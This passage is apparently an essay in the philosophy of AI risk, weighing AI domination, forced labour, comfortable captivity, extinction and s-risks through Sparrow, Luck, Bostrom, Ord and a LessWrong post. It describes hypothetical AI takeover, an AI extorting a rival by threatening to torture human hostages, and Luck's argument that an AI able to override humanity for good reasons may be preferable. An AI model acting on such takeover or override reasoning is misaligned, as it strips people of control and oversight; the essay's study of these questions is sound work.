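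Sparrow spends most of his effort on the third premise. He argues that a friendly AI that interfered only when this was good for people would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. People wouldn't be free even if it asked them what they wanted and carried out their wishes, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", so that people can stop a ruler who fails to convince them. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can, in the last resort, overthrow a government.

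Sparrow argues that people would still be at an AI's mercy even if its makers guaranteed that it would never want to hurt anyone, because it could hurt them if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI that couldn't act against human interests would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and is unsure whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent.

He also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would fail it, because they would always be trying to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners. But the test assumes that people can tell when someone dominates them. If the AI had removed the miners' fear, they might look straight into its cameras and feel like its equals.

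Sparrow's argument explains what could be wrong with comfortable keeping, where nobody suffers, but not why forced labour is worse. The AI has the same power over people in all three cases, so if power were all that mattered, forced labour would be no worse than comfortable keeping. Sparrow doesn't deny that other things matter. He accepts that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, and one might be that they would otherwise die.

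People might even choose to give up control. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which they become "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because making decisions is tiring. On Pettit's theory, they would remain free only as long as they could withdraw their consent.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck points out that Sparrow's reasons apply just as well to God. A perfectly good God would interfere only for good reasons, but people still couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we shouldn't want God to exist either, so anyone who would like there to be a God, even a nonbeliever, has to reject one of the premises. Many philosophers also conceive of God as an agent who can't have evil desires, so perhaps an AI that couldn't want to harm people would be an agent too, despite Sparrow's doubt.

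Luck rejects the first premise. He imagines a future in which people grow decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. If their AI can't act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as we can while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons.

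Luck compares this to parenting. Parents dominate young children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing this power altogether would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because children grow up and courts can remove them from cruel parents. Luck says he isn't arguing that adults are like children.

The comparison with God won't persuade someone who is willing to conclude that a God would be a tyrant. The two futures are more persuasive because they don't depend on religion, but they assume that the AI is right. People living under a real AI would have trouble telling whether it had stopped them from committing an atrocity or from doing something it merely disliked. Luck admits he isn't confident that even a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

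Luck's reply doesn't justify an AI that exploits people, because an AI that sends people to the mines for copper isn't interfering for the right reasons. Sparrow and Luck would disagree only about an AI that keeps people in comfort out of concern for them and leaves them as free as it can.

Domination by an AI would also be harder to end than domination by people. When an institution has too much power, Pettit's followers recommend reforming it, for example by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such reforms can't remove an AI's power if that power comes from being far more capable than its overseers. A new oversight board would still be far less capable than the AI.

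### Existential catastrophe without extinction

A third way to judge these cases is by their long-term effect on humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens all of humanity with annihilation or with permanent damage that drastically reduces its potential to live the kind of life it aspires to. His smaller-scale example of such damage is the permanent enslavement of a people. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and from an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

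Permanent forced labour would be an existential catastrophe on both definitions, even if the AI never killed anyone. A century of forced labour followed by a full recovery probably wouldn't be, although billions of people might have lived and died in misery. If the AI kept people in comfort but never let them regain power, that could be an existential catastrophe. So ranking outcomes by long-run potential can reverse the order given by ranking them only by how people live.

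If AI kept humans comfortable but powerless forever, how bad that would be depends partly on what humanity could have done otherwise. If people could have filled the galaxy with good lives, then keeping only the Earth would mean losing nearly everything. It also depends on what the AI does with the rest of the galaxy. Ord says his definition isn't meant to imply that only humans count, and he mentions humanity's successors among those who might. A galaxy full of AI systems might be worth a great deal if they had good lives of their own, or nothing if they had no experiences at all.

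Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* examines whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice can change whether AI rule counts as one. Suppose that a free humanity has a 10% chance of creating a future worth 100 and otherwise creates one worth 10, so the expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. An AI then takes over and keeps people in comfort for ever, which is worth 20. The best future open to humanity has fallen from 100 to 20, so most of its potential is gone, but the expected value has risen slightly. Anyone who thinks that people would probably waste their freedom therefore has less reason to regret losing it.

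### People who already have little power

Some people doubt that disempowerment would make much difference to anyone except politicians and billionaires. Most people have no influence over where civilisation is going, and human societies often pursue goals that their members never chose. If an AI gave everyone a comfortable life, an ordinary person might hardly notice that humanity had lost control.

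One reply is that disempowerment could take two quite different forms. Humanity might lose access to the stars but go on developing in its own way on Earth, or the AI might keep intervening to shape human culture to its own taste. Doubt about how bad disempowerment would be is more reasonable in the first case. In the second, the AI could interfere with choices that people without political power still make for themselves, such as how they raise their children and what they believe.

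The doubt also leaves out the power that people have as a group. A million textile workers on strike may change a country's labour laws, even though none of them could do it alone. Dictators die, and their subjects sometimes overthrow them. After an AI takeover, people couldn't gain control by acting together, and the AI wouldn't die of old age. Someone who is powerless today would lose the chance that her grandchildren would have power.

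### When exploitation would be better than extinction

Suppose *n* people live under an exploitative AI for *t* years, and that each year is worth *u* to the person who lives it. If *u* is negative, the year is worse than nothing. There is also a chance *p* that people later regain control, which would lead to a future worth *V*. If extinction counts as zero and benefits to different people simply add up, exploitation is better than extinction when

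*nut* + *pV* > 0

If the lives of exploited humans are worth living, *u* is positive and exploitation is better than extinction, even with no hope of regaining power. Their lives would obviously be worth living if they were kept in comfort. The same could hold under some forced labour, since someone who works long days under threat may still love her family and want to go on living.

If *u* is negative, whether exploitation is better than extinction depends on the chance of recovery. Suppose a billion people work for 50 years in conditions so bad that *u* is −1, which adds up to −50 billion. If they recovered, there might be ten billion people with *u* at +1 for a million years, which adds up to 10 million billion. Exploitation would then be better than extinction if the chance of recovery were more than one in 200,000.

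Many people would reject that conclusion. The miners would suffer for the sake of people who might never exist, and would get none of the benefit. Someone who sees no reason to create happy people would ignore most of *V*. Someone who thinks preventing agony matters far more than creating happiness would give *u* extra weight when it was negative.

Recovery might also be very unlikely. People's best chance would come while the AI still needed their labour. If it killed them once robots could do the work, exploitation would only have delayed extinction. Each worker would have gained some years in the mines, which would be better than dying at the start only if those years were worth living.

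### Outcomes worse than extinction

In the worst outcomes, people suffer greatly for a very long time and can't escape by dying. Researchers call risks of suffering on an enormous scale s-risks. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* considers how people alive today might end up in such an outcome. An AI could have spiteful goals, people could misuse an AI that obeyed them, or developers could narrowly fail to give an AI the right goals. For example, an AI that valued living humans but not their comfort might keep billions of people alive and in pain. The essay gives reasons to think that extinction is much more likely than any of these, but describes the probabilities as very hard to estimate.

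An AI might also hurt people to get something from someone else. Suppose one AI holds a million people captive and a rival AI cares about them. The captor could demand half of the rival's power stations and threaten to torture the captives if the rival refused. The threat would be worthwhile because the rival cares about people, though that concern would usually protect them. If the rival refused, the captor might carry out the threat so that others would believe it next time. An AI that had no use for human labour could still keep people alive as hostages.

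Even aligned AI could lead to great suffering. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), jonleighton and david-veldran argue that AI could faithfully follow human values that give little priority to preventing suffering, and make today's moral blind spots permanent. They think AI safety researchers pay too little attention to this risk.

### Would a weaker AI cause more suffering?

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people would suffer less if humanity were defeated by a very capable misaligned superintelligence (ASI) than by a weaker one. A very capable ASI might kill everyone within days, before most people understood what was happening, whereas a weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder weapons.

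The post's more interesting argument is that survivors might suffer because an AI isn't capable enough to do without them. People farm animals because they can't yet make meat and leather as cheaply without them, and they breed dogs into painful shapes because they can't get what they want from a dog in any other way. A weaker AI might similarly need people as workers, or as parts of systems that it couldn't build from scratch. A capable enough AI could satisfy even an odd preference about humans with artificial substitutes, though the post notes that the substitutes might suffer too.

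The danger would therefore be greatest when an AI could overpower humanity but couldn't yet replace it. The post concludes that even people who expect alignment to fail should try to delay the failure until AI is more capable. The danger depends on how capable the AI is when it turns on people, which is different from how fast AI improves, because a fast-improving AI could still rebel early.

The strongest objection to this advice, as the post acknowledges, is that a weaker AI is more likely to fail, and a failed attempt could warn people in time to prevent the next one. The post replies that its claim is only about cases where the AI wins. But anyone deciding when to risk failure also has to consider the cases where the AI loses. Suppose a weak AI would cause ten times as much suffering as a strong one if it won, but had only a 5% chance of winning, compared with 80% for the strong one.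 The expected suffering is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the weak AI and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the strong one, before counting the value of any warning or the suffering in failed attempts.

Needing people doesn't always lead an AI to treat them worse, because people, unlike chickens, can strike. In the earlier example, where people and the AI had equal bargaining power, people's payoff was highest when the AI depended on them completely and fell as it became more independent. The comparison with farming fits better when the AI has all the bargaining power, because it then gives people only what they need to keep working.

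A reader objected that the argument fails for an AI that wants people to suffer. The reply was that a weak AI of this kind would soon become strong, so its early weakness would hardly matter. But an AI that exploited people for their labour would also become stronger and then stop needing them. The extra suffering would last only while it needed them, which could be a few years or many decades.

The claim about substitutes is the weakest part of the argument. An AI might want real people rather than imitations, just as many dog owners wouldn't accept a robot dog. In that case, a more capable AI could keep more people, keep them longer, and alter them more thoroughly.

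Even if the post is right about suffering, a stronger AI would not necessarily be better overall. A quick extinction would prevent all later suffering, but also every good life and any chance of recovery. Someone who cared mainly about humanity's potential might prefer the weaker AI because it would keep people alive, which is the post's reason for concern.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

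Some of these disputes would end if people knew enough about how the AI would behave, but others would continue even if people agreed on every fact.

| Question | What facts could settle | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Is engineered contentment good for people? | Whether they really feel content, and for how long | Whether wellbeing requires more than feeling content or getting what one wants |
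| Would a kind AI master be bad? | Whether it would interfere only for good reasons | Whether being at its mercy is bad in itself |
| Is permanent comfort under AI rule a catastrophe? | What a free humanity would probably have achieved | How much people who don't yet exist count |
| Would a weaker AI be worse? | How long it would need people, and how it would treat them | Whether good lives can make up for terrible ones |

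The comparison with extinction depends on the value of *u*, which involves both kinds of question. Asking people under AI rule whether their lives were worth living might not be enough to determine it. A frightened worker might say yes to avoid punishment, and a contented one might say yes because the AI had made her want nothing else. More honest interviews would deal with the first problem, but someone would still have to decide whether the contented worker's answer should count.
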